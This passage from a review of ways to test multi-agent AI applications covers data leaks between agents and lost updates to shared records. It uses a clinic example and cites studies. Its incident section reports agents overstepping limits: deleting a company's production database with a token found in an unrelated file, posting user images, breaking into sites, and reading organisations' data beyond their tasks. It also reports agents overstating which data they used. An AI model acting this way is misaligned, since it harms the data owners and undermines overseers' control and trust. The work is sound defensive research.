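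3. **Vary the runs.** FLARE changes an agent's model, the randomness of its output or the order in which the agents start. If a change produces a behaviour that no earlier run showed, FLARE uses that kind of change more often. It leaves the user's request alone in this step, because a different request would need a different specification.
4. **Judge the logs.** One agent compares the log with the specification and reports violations. A second agent checks the report, and the two discuss it until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

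Hui and colleagues tried FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. It covered 96.9% of the listed speaking orders and 91.1% of the listed behaviours of individual agents, though FLARE itself generated both lists. It found 61 failures, of which five were ordinary crashes and 56 were specific to multi-agent behaviour. In the paper's introduction, the crashes are additional to the 61, but the result tables include them in that total. Three existing fuzzers each found between two and six crashes and no other failures.

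| Kind of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent does its task wrongly or not at all | 25 |
| An agent omits, misuses or can't recover from a tool call | 16 |
| The job ends too early or not at all | 11 |
| Agents speak in the wrong order | 4 |
| Crash | 5 |

Human reviewers checked 64 parts of the specifications and accepted 61 as accurate. The number of failures FLARE finds depends on the model it uses. On the same applications, it found 56 multi-agent failures with GPT-4.1 and 67 with Gemini 3 Pro.

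The table has no category for leaks or corrupted records, although the paper's introduction gives both as examples of what can go wrong. In one failure close to record corruption, an agent that had to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan instead. Saving the result under "Rome" would have corrupted a record, but FLARE would still have classed the failure as a deviation from instructions.

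FLARE already reports agents that exceed their responsibilities, and it could probably find some leaks if its specification listed the fields that each agent may send to each of the others. That list has to come from somewhere other than the code, because a specification extracted from the code can repeat the code's mistakes. For example, a model that reads the clinic's code may well record the default handoff as the intended behaviour.

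The judging agents would also need complete messages. FLARE keeps the logs short by giving the judging agents only excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of what each agent wrote, so they would miss a diagnosis elsewhere in a long handoff.

To detect corrupted records, FLARE would have to save the stored data before and after each run and compare the result with what the agents should have produced. It would also have to vary the timing, because changing the order in which agents speak doesn't make an insurer's payment arrive between the billing agent's read and its write.

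### Finding leaks in text

Once a tester has an allowed set, they still need a way to recognise forbidden fields in messages. AgentLeak (El Yagoubi et al.) combined three methods for this and compared them on 1,000 passages.

| Method | Leaks found | Clean passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
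| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

A planted marker is a unique string, such as an invented policy number, that the tester puts into a sensitive field. If the string turns up in a handoff, the field has leaked. Finding the marker where the tester expects it also confirms that the recording software works. But if an agent describes the field in its own words, it leaves the marker out, and the test misses the leak.

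Pattern matching looks for data with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, diagnostic codes and card numbers with a valid check digit. It works on real data as well as planted data, but it misses paraphrases too. It can also mistake a harmless number for a sensitive one. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite a support ticket numbered TIC-987-65-4321, whose digits look like a social security number.

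The model judge compares meanings, so it finds most paraphrases. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more leaks. In a calibration test on 200 passages, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of clean passages at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.72.

The table shows fewer false alarms for the combined method than for the judge alone, which is impossible if the combined method flags a passage whenever any of the three methods does. Elsewhere, the paper gives the judge's rate as 4.8%, so the table's 6.2% may be an error.

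Either rate could be a burden in daily use. The paper's reported precision implies that about half of the test passages contained leaks. If instead only 10 of the clinic's 1,000 daily messages leaked something, the combined method would find about 9 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be real. If a third of the messages leaked something, as in some of AgentLeak's experiments, about nine alarms in ten would be real.

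### Tracing data from tool to tool

In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the oracle problem by writing the test requests themselves, so they know in advance which data the user wants to send.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The tool that opens the file returns the whole record, and the agent sends the auditor the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

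$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, and $D_{trans}$ is what it sent. $D_{int}$ is what the user asked it to send, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else the task needed. In the example, $D_{int}$ contains the date and the amount, $D_{nec}$ is empty, and $D_{OE}$ contains the card number and the security code.

AgentRaft looks for such cases as follows:

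1. It draws a graph of the agent's tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the output of the first can serve as input for the second. A check of data types removes impossible pairs, and a model removes pairs that make no sense.
2. It finds every path in the graph from a tool that retrieves the user's data to a tool that sends data to a third party.
3. For each path, it divides the fields of a test file into those the user will ask to send and the rest. A model then writes a natural request that should lead the agent along the path.
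4. It runs the request and follows the remaining fields through the tool calls. A model matches fields that the agent has reworded or combined.
5. If one of these fields reaches the third party, three models vote on whether leaving it out would have prevented the agent from fulfilling the request. If a majority thinks not, AgentRaft reports a leak.

A vote among three models was much more accurate than any single model. In a set of office tasks with 168 over-exposed fields, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Plus each missed between 16 and 22 fields and wrongly flagged between 8 and 22 harmless ones. When they voted, they missed 3 and wrongly flagged 4, so the models seldom made the same mistake.

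Lin and colleagues tested AgentRaft on four agents that they had equipped with common tools. It reported leaks on 319 of 474 paths, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of those (92.5%). The researchers could not measure how many leaks it missed, because nobody has a complete list. They also report that, with 150 requests, AgentRaft covered 98.7% of the 76 leaking paths that one of its earlier runs had found. Random requests found under a fifth of them. This suggests that AgentRaft finds such paths quickly, but it doesn't show how many others exist. AgentRaft can only test paths in its graph of connections between tools, and the graph missed 67 of 720 real connections.

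In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues ran five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that only the surrounding software differed. Leaks occurred in 759 of 2,337 path tests (32.5%). When an agent did leak, about 80% of the fields it sent were surplus. Claude Code leaked in 11.7% of individual requests and Codex in 33.6%. These rates show that the surrounding software affects leakage, but they don't measure how often the products leak with the models their users normally choose.

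AgentRaft would test the clinic's confirmation email but not its handoff, because Lin and colleagues count only data that reaches a third party, not transfers between components that work for the same user. A developer could extend the method by treating each agent as a separate recipient. The voting models would have to judge what each agent needs for its part of the job, which may be harder than judging what an auditor needs.

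### Comparing final records

The most direct test for corrupted records is to run the application on a copy of the database and inspect the result. AppWorld, the simulated set of apps from the study of shared logins, works this way. The agent can complete the task by any route, and the tests then check the databases to see whether it made the requested changes and whether it changed anything else.

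The tester can check the clinic's balance after the $40 charge and $120 insurance payment against a single correct value. Open-ended jobs, such as booking any free morning, need handwritten conditions like those of Lyu and colleagues, which cover only the cases their writers anticipated. AppWorld's tests have the same limitation, as the purchase with another user's saved card showed.

A test that checks stored records will miss most leaks because they leave no trace in those records. For example, a handoff between two agents changes no record, so the test can't detect a leak there. If a simulated email app saves sent messages as records, a tester can search them for forbidden fields.

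Comparing the database with an expected state also works poorly once the application is in use, because patients and insurers keep changing the real accounts and nobody knows what the whole database should contain at any given moment. The clinic can still check each balance against a list of charges and payments, as long as the agents can add to the list but not overwrite it. A nightly check would find the $240 balance, though perhaps after the patient has received the bill.

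### Histories of reads and writes

Khan's detectors search a history of reads and writes for the anomalies defined earlier, so they work without an expected balance. One such anomaly is stale-generation, in which a value changes between an agent's read and its write.

Khan used a tool that checks proofs about programs to prove that the stale-generation detector reports every history that meets the definition and no others. The proof doesn't show that a reported history caused harm, because a stale read may change nothing. Khan suggests adding to each alarm an estimate of how likely an agent in that role is to decide differently with the current value. The application could then stop a reviewer but let an editor continue. The proof doesn't cover these estimates.

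The guarantee also requires a complete history, which ordinary logs rarely provide. To find a causal cascade exactly, for example, a detector needs a record of which steps the application later cancelled and which operations had read their results. If the log lacks this information, Khan's detector uses a simpler test that flags any value that an agent read but no logged operation wrote. The test also flags a balance that was already in the account when logging began. The clinic could avoid such false alarms by logging all starting values as writes.

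Different log formats are another obstacle. In Khan's search of the MAST collection, the conversion software could read only 600 of the 1,242 traces. It could use 13 of the 597 traces from AG2 and none of those from AppWorld. A developer who wants to use such a detector should probably design the log for it from the start and record every read with the version of the value read.

### Reads that nobody logged

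*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) shows how hard it is to know what an agent has read. S-Bus is a program that sits between the agents and their shared data and logs every item an agent fetches, along with the item's version. When the agent tries to save something, S-Bus checks the log and rejects the write if any of those items has changed since the agent fetched it.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads that a database is PostgreSQL and writes instructions for changing it. Meanwhile, another agent switches the database to SQLite. The two agents write to different items, so checking only the item being saved would not reveal the conflict. S-Bus rejects the instructions because the database description has changed since the first agent read it.

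This check depends on how complete the log is. In coding tasks with four agents, S-Bus could observe only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items within a single step, with a range of 16.4% to 48.9% across task types. Much of the gap arises because items stay in an agent's context after it reads them, so an agent can fetch an item in step 2 and rely on it in step 9 without fetching it again. When S-Bus kept its log for a whole session, coverage rose to 99.8%.

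That figure relies partly on the agents' own reports of which items they used. In a sample of 400 cases, a model judge found that 32% of the uses the agents claimed were not real, and a human reviewer put the share at 49%. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of genuine uses, but this doesn't seem to follow, because if the log contains nearly everything the agents claimed, it also contains nearly all the genuine uses among those claims. Exaggerated reports suggest instead that the log contains many items the agents fetched and ignored, and a change to any of them can cause a false alarm. How often agents use an item without reporting it remains unknown.

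Text analysis recovers some hidden reads. Khan tested two ways of inferring from agents' output which items they had used, and checked the results against the agents' own reports. A search for the items' names found 7% of the reported uses. GPT-4o found 59%, and 92% of the uses it identified matched the reports. As with leaks, a search for exact words misses most of what a model can recognise by meaning.

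S-Bus can't log information that an agent learned without fetching it. Suppose the intake agent mentions in a handoff that the doctor is in room 4, and the scheduling agent writes this into the appointment. If the doctor has since moved to room 6, S-Bus can't detect that the scheduling agent used an outdated room, because it has no record of that agent fetching the room.

### Clean and disturbed runs

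A tester without rules can also run the same task twice, once normally and once with a disturbance, and compare the traces. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure how far a fault spreads. It starts both runs from the same database, changes one part of one run, such as an account number in one agent's output, and compares what every agent wrote in the two runs.

The comparison covers numbers, names, text and decisions. If $N^0$ is the set of numbers an agent produced in the clean run and $N$ the set in the disturbed run, the deviation in numbers is

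$$d_{\text{num}} = 1 - \frac{|N \cap N^0|}{|N \cup N^0|}$$

Suppose that in the clean run, the insurer's payment arrives before the billing agent starts. The agent reads $80, adds the $40 fee and writes $120. In the disturbed run, the payment arrives after the agent's read, so the agent reads $200, adds the $40 fee and writes $240. The two sets of numbers share one of five distinct values, so the deviation is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. The deviation doesn't depend on the size of an error, so writing $121 instead of $120 would add as much to it as writing $240.

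Rahman and colleagues call the deviation of the disturbed agents local harm and the total deviation of all agents global harm. The amplification is global harm divided by local harm. If the disturbed agent deviates by 0.2 and the agents after it deviate by 0.4 in total, the global harm is 0.6 and the amplification is 3.

One study tested a finance application with seven specialist agents, mostly with deliberate attacks. A single compromised agent produced the strongest amplification, and faults that persisted in memory did the most damage. In the test closest to an unintended failure, no agent was compromised, but all of them read the same faulty information. This disturbance succeeded more often than any other.

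For the clinic, the method can miss a leak that also occurs in the undisturbed run. If the default handoff sends 26 surplus fields in both runs, the comparison shows no deviation. Models' answers also vary without any disturbance, so a tester would have to repeat the undisturbed run several times to learn how much deviation is normal.

### Checks during operation

A live monitor has to finish its check before the application sends an email or changes a balance. S-Bus checks for outdated writes this way, and its results give an idea of the detection rate, false alarms and delay.

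In one experiment, four agents planned data systems in eight subject areas. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) were based on a version that had since changed. With the check on, S-Bus accepted no such writes out of 638. However, both counts come from S-Bus's own log, so they don't account for reads that the log missed. The workload also made conflicts almost inevitable. In a separate test with heavy competition for the same items, S-Bus rejected outdated writes as reliably as the databases PostgreSQL and Redis did. Its main advantage is that agents don't have to declare what they read.

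Khan does not report a rate of false alarms, but one result suggests they could be common. In 600 trials where each agent wrote only to its own item, a model judge found the final work coherent every time, whether the agents had read current or outdated versions. On that evidence, many rejected writes would have done no visible harm. However, the judge assessed only coherence, so it could have missed errors in the content, such as a coherent bill that was wrong.

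The check can slow runs considerably when many agents write to the same item. In one such test, runs took a median of 131 seconds with the check and 38 seconds without it, presumably because agents had to redo rejected work. The runs without the check lost three quarters of the agents' contributions. With 32 agents competing for one item, each needed up to 28 retries for a 95% chance of success.

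A live monitor for leaks would have to judge each message before delivery. AgentRaft's timings suggest that having several judges vote need not be slow, since using three judges instead of one added about 0.9 seconds per request. A false alarm would cause a longer delay, because someone would have to review the message or the agent would have to rewrite it.

HARP includes a monitor called IntegrityGuard, which checks whether the different parts of a trace are consistent. Of the five settings that Rahman and colleagues compared, including one with no defence, IntegrityGuard allowed the fewest successful attacks and the least global harm, but it also made the application less useful or more expensive. When the clinic leaks by default, a consistency check has less evidence to detect, because a handoff with the patient's true diagnosis is consistent with everything else in the trace.

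### A clinic log with both failures

The following log contains one leak and one lost update. The patient's record lists diabetes as a diagnostic code, and the scheduling agent is allowed to receive only the patient's name, phone number and preferred times.

| Event | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | The intake agent fetches the patient's record, with 29 fields |
| 2 | 09:00:06 | The intake agent sends the scheduling agent the name, phone number and preferred times, and adds that the patient is watching her blood sugar |
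| 3 | 09:00:08 | The billing agent reads the balance, $200 |
| 4 | 09:00:11 | The insurance agent posts a $120 payment and sets the balance to $80 |
| 5 | 09:00:15 | The billing agent adds the $40 fee to the $200 it read and sets the balance to $240 |
| 6 | 09:00:17 | The intake agent tells the patient that the appointment is booked and the fee is on her account |

Event 2 is the leak and event 5 loses the payment. The answer in event 6 mentions neither.

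| Method | Leak in event 2 | Lost update in event 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers and patterns | Missed, because the agent paraphrased the diagnosis | Missed |
| AgentLeak's model judge | Probably found, given the allowed set | Missed |
| FLARE | Probably missed, unless someone adds the allowed set | Missed, unless someone adds rules for the balance |
| AgentRaft | Outside its scope, because no third party receives the data | Missed |
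| Comparison with the expected balance of $120 | Missed | Found after the run |
| Khan's stale-generation detector | Missed | Found, because the balance changed in event 4 |
| S-Bus | Missed | Stopped before the write takes effect |
| HARP's comparison of two runs | Missed if the clean run contains the same remark | Found if the tester uses the timing of the payment as the disturbance |

No single method in the table finds both failures, so the clinic would need at least two. It could reasonably use a model judge for the messages and a check on the balance.

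Small changes to the log would change which methods find the errors. If the intake agent had included the diagnostic code itself in event 2, pattern matching would have found the leak. If the billing agent had taken the $200 from another agent's message instead of reading the account, event 3 would be missing. Khan's detector would then have no read to compare with the insurer's payment and would report nothing, but a comparison with the expected balance would still show that the patient's balance is $120 too high.

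## Recorded cases in deployed software

Most published rates of leaks and corrupted records come from tests. Few recorded cases from deployed software involve several agents, and fewer still include enough detail to establish the cause. The best documented is a bug in deer-flow, an open-source application from ByteDance. According to bytedance/deer-flow's *Repository Issues* page, the application researches and writes code with the help of subagents, on tasks that take minutes to hours.

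### A to-do list that disappeared

In May 2026, someone reported that deer-flow's to-do list was visible during a run but disappeared when the run ended. Khan reproduced the loss with the project's own code.

The application is built on LangGraph, in which a program consists of steps that share data through named channels. Each step returns new values for some of the channels. If a channel holds the value $v$ and a step returns the update $u$, LangGraph by default keeps only the update:

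$$r(v, u) = u$$

In deer-flow, a later step returned an update with `None` ("no value") for the to-do list. Under the default rule, `None` replaced the whole list.

The fix gave the channel a reducer, a function that combines the stored value with the update. With deer-flow's reducer, an update of None leaves the stored list $v$ unchanged, so $r(v, \text{None}) = v$. Khan tested both rules on a list of two tasks.

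| Rule | List before the later step | Update | List at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Two tasks | `None` | Empty |
| With the reducer | Two tasks | `None` | Two tasks |

Nobody saw an error message because LangGraph checks only for two steps writing to the same channel in the same round. When that happens, the program stops and reports that the channel "can receive only one value per step". In deer-flow, the writes came in different rounds, so LangGraph handled the second as an ordinary update. Khan's reproduction doesn't call a language model, so the fault lies in ordinary software and doesn't depend on an agent misjudging anything.

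Khan calls this a lost update, but unlike the clinic's lost payment, it would have happened even with a lock. The steps in deer-flow already ran in order, so the later step would still have erased the list. Khan also doesn't establish that a different agent ran the later step, so a single agent may have caused the bug, even though the application was multi-agent.

The repair conflicted with a component of LangChain, a companion toolkit, that declares the same to-do channel with a different data type. Removing the reducer resolved the conflict but brought back the loss. Khan recommends that all components use the same declaration for the channel, which is hard to arrange when different teams write them. The conflict does produce an error message, so developers notice it.

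Khan also proved that a channel never loses an update if it appends every one. Appending suits a log better than a to-do list, because an agent must also be able to remove tasks.

Three other reports from the same month concern deer-flow's records of its own work:

- In bytedance/deer-flow's *[Stability][BUG-002] Subagent task completes internally but parent task result fails* (2026), a subagent finished its job, but the tool that should have returned the result crashed, so the lead agent received a failure message.
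- In bytedance/deer-flow's *[Stability][BUG-007] Subagent completed task still renders as running* (2026), the screen showed a subagent at work after the database had recorded the run as a success.
- In bytedance/deer-flow's *[Stability][BUG-004] Persistence can remain stale running or hit SQLite lock under stress* (2026), many large writes damaged the database, which could go on listing a run as active after it had failed or finished.

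The first bug is the most worrying for an application like the clinic's, because a lead agent that is wrongly told a booking failed may well book again. The project has closed all three reports.

### How often real code shares state this way

Khan searched GitHub for the error that LangGraph raises when two steps write to one channel in the same round. The error appeared in bug reports or proposed changes in 44 repositories, 34 of which belonged to outside projects, including the popular tools Flowise and CopilotKit.

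This count shows that developers outside the laboratory run into conflicting writes, but not how often. It leaves out silent conflicts, which produce no error message to search for. It may also include false alarms, because one LangGraph user reported the error when parallel steps were updating different channels.

Khan also examined sixteen common ways of arranging agents. Six of them, including swarms and hierarchical teams, let one agent read a channel while another writes to it in the same round. The other ten avoid this by giving agents separate channels, combining their updates or running them in sequence. When Khan forced agents in the six risky designs to work simultaneously, stale reads occurred in all 20 runs of each design, with each of three models, while the safe designs had none.

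An application's design therefore largely determines whether this failure is possible. How many deployed applications use a risky design is a separate question. Khan found no stale-generation anomalies in 600 traces, but the agents in those traces seldom read and then wrote shared data. The true rate for similar traces is probably below 0.61%, which is weak evidence about agents that manage bookings or accounts.

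Letta's documentation warns that agents editing the same memory block can lose updates, and advises developers to give each agent its own section. AutoGen avoids this problem by having agents keep their own data and exchange messages. But one AutoGen user described an atomicity failure in which a workflow saved a finished agent's output without queuing the next agent, so the job got stuck after an interruption.

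### What coding assistants damage

The largest collection of real failures covers coding assistants, most of which work as single agents. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 reports from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures that arose in ordinary use.

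| Category | Incidents | Share of 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | 8.0% | An agent copied production secrets from a local file into a web request |
| Data corruption | 10 | 1.8% | A file-writing tool garbled characters outside the basic alphabet |

An incident can belong to several categories. The secrets category includes models reproducing private training data, which apparently accounts for 12 of the 44 cases and is not a leak between agents or tools. The data corruption category is narrow. When Al Hasan and Biswas classified incidents by consequence instead, they counted 170 with data loss, a label that includes corrupted files.

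The most common failure, with 221 incidents, was an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. The selection of sources partly explains why model behaviour looks like the main cause. The researchers also considered six agent frameworks but excluded them because their bug reports mostly concerned the surrounding software, so a bug like deer-flow's would have had little chance of entering the collection. Even among the collected incidents, the researchers attributed 6 of a sample of 15 to the surrounding software and 9 to the model.

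The study can't provide failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the assistants completed without trouble. Its counts of 134 destructive operations and 10 corruptions also don't establish how common each is relative to the other, because developers notice missing code quickly but may not find a wrong value for months. Corruption could also be rarer in programming than elsewhere, because tests and version histories help to catch it.

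### Incidents in the news

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on a public account by the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found for the purpose in an unrelated file. Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later.

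The agent decided to delete, but ordinary security weaknesses made the consequences much worse. The agent could read a token that permitted the deletion, and the backups were within reach. Al Hasan and Biswas mention a similar case from July 2025, in which Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports that the agents posted links to 53 user-uploaded images without the company's knowledge. OpenAI had most of the images removed but did not disclose when or how the agents had posted them, according to a Korean article based on Reuters (문, 2026, *오픈AI 에이전트,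 '챗GPT' 개인 이용자 이미지 무단 유출 논란*). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agents chose to publish the images or whether a faulty permission or default setting caused the posts.

In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several AI developers had read personal data and confidential records on the live systems of Indian organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) compiles the details from TechCrunch and The Hindu. The developers were testing their models on the open internet when the agents went beyond their assigned tasks. The agents got in through credentials that the organisations had left exposed in configuration files and public code, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. This comes close to an intrusion, although nobody is known to have told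 the agents to break in.

Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots, some showing customer records, in public repositories. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a smaller case in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, searched the computer's settings instead and leaked working passwords.

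| Case | Outcome | Where the fault lay | Agents involved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deer-flow's to-do list | Corrupted record | Default rule for updates | Several in the application, perhaps one in the fault | Public bug report and working reproduction |
| PocketOS | Deleted records | Agent's decision, exposed token, unprotected backups | One | Founder's account |
| OpenAI's user images | Leak | Undisclosed | Unclear | Company disclosure, through the press |
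| Indian organisations | Leak | Agents' decisions, exposed credentials, broad permissions | Unclear | Government agency, without names |
| Public screenshots | Leak | Agents' use of public repositories | Unclear | Press report |
| Missing configuration file | Leak | Agent's search for settings | One | Press report |

None of these leaks is known to have started with a handoff between agents. In AgentLeak's tests, messages between agents exposed forbidden data in about two thirds of runs, so the lack of public cases is probably due more to how few people can see such messages than to how rare the leaks are.

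### Why silent failures go unreported

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute in Australia listed "limited precedent", meaning a lack of established standards and practices, among the difficulties of governing multi-agent applications. Public evidence about failures has grown since then, but mostly for single agents. It includes the 547 incidents with coding assistants and the 188 cases of damage without an attacker counted in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The two collections may overlap, and Cyera has a commercial interest in showing that such damage is common because it sells software for controlling agents.

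Public data on leaks and corrupted records between agents is still scarce, partly because the people affected often can't detect the failure. CERT-In said the Indian organisations had not been able to discover the access themselves. It was found through the developers' reports and the agency's own search. OpenAI found the posted images only while investigating another incident, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects its review to take months. If a company with access to its own logs needs that long, a patient has little chance of finding out that a scheduling agent received her diagnosis.

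People notice other failures only through their side effects. In one of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small project without warning. The developer learned of it six months later from a $2,400 bill. Similarly, a patient might notice a missing insurance payment, but the clinic could easily assume it was a typing error and correct the balance without examining the agents' trace.

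Even diagnosed failures may stay private. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public bug reports favour severe, visible problems and probably underrepresent companies that fix bugs internally. A company that finds surplus data in its agents' messages has little incentive to disclose it if no outsider has seen the data.

All this makes a low number of public cases weak evidence that the failures are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. Many applications may avoid lost updates because their agents work in sequence or never write to the same record. Khan suggests that to find out, researchers would have to record reads and writes in deployed applications and collect the traces at scale, with ethical clearance. A clinic would have to give outsiders traces containing patient data, unless it ran the analysis itself and published only the counts.
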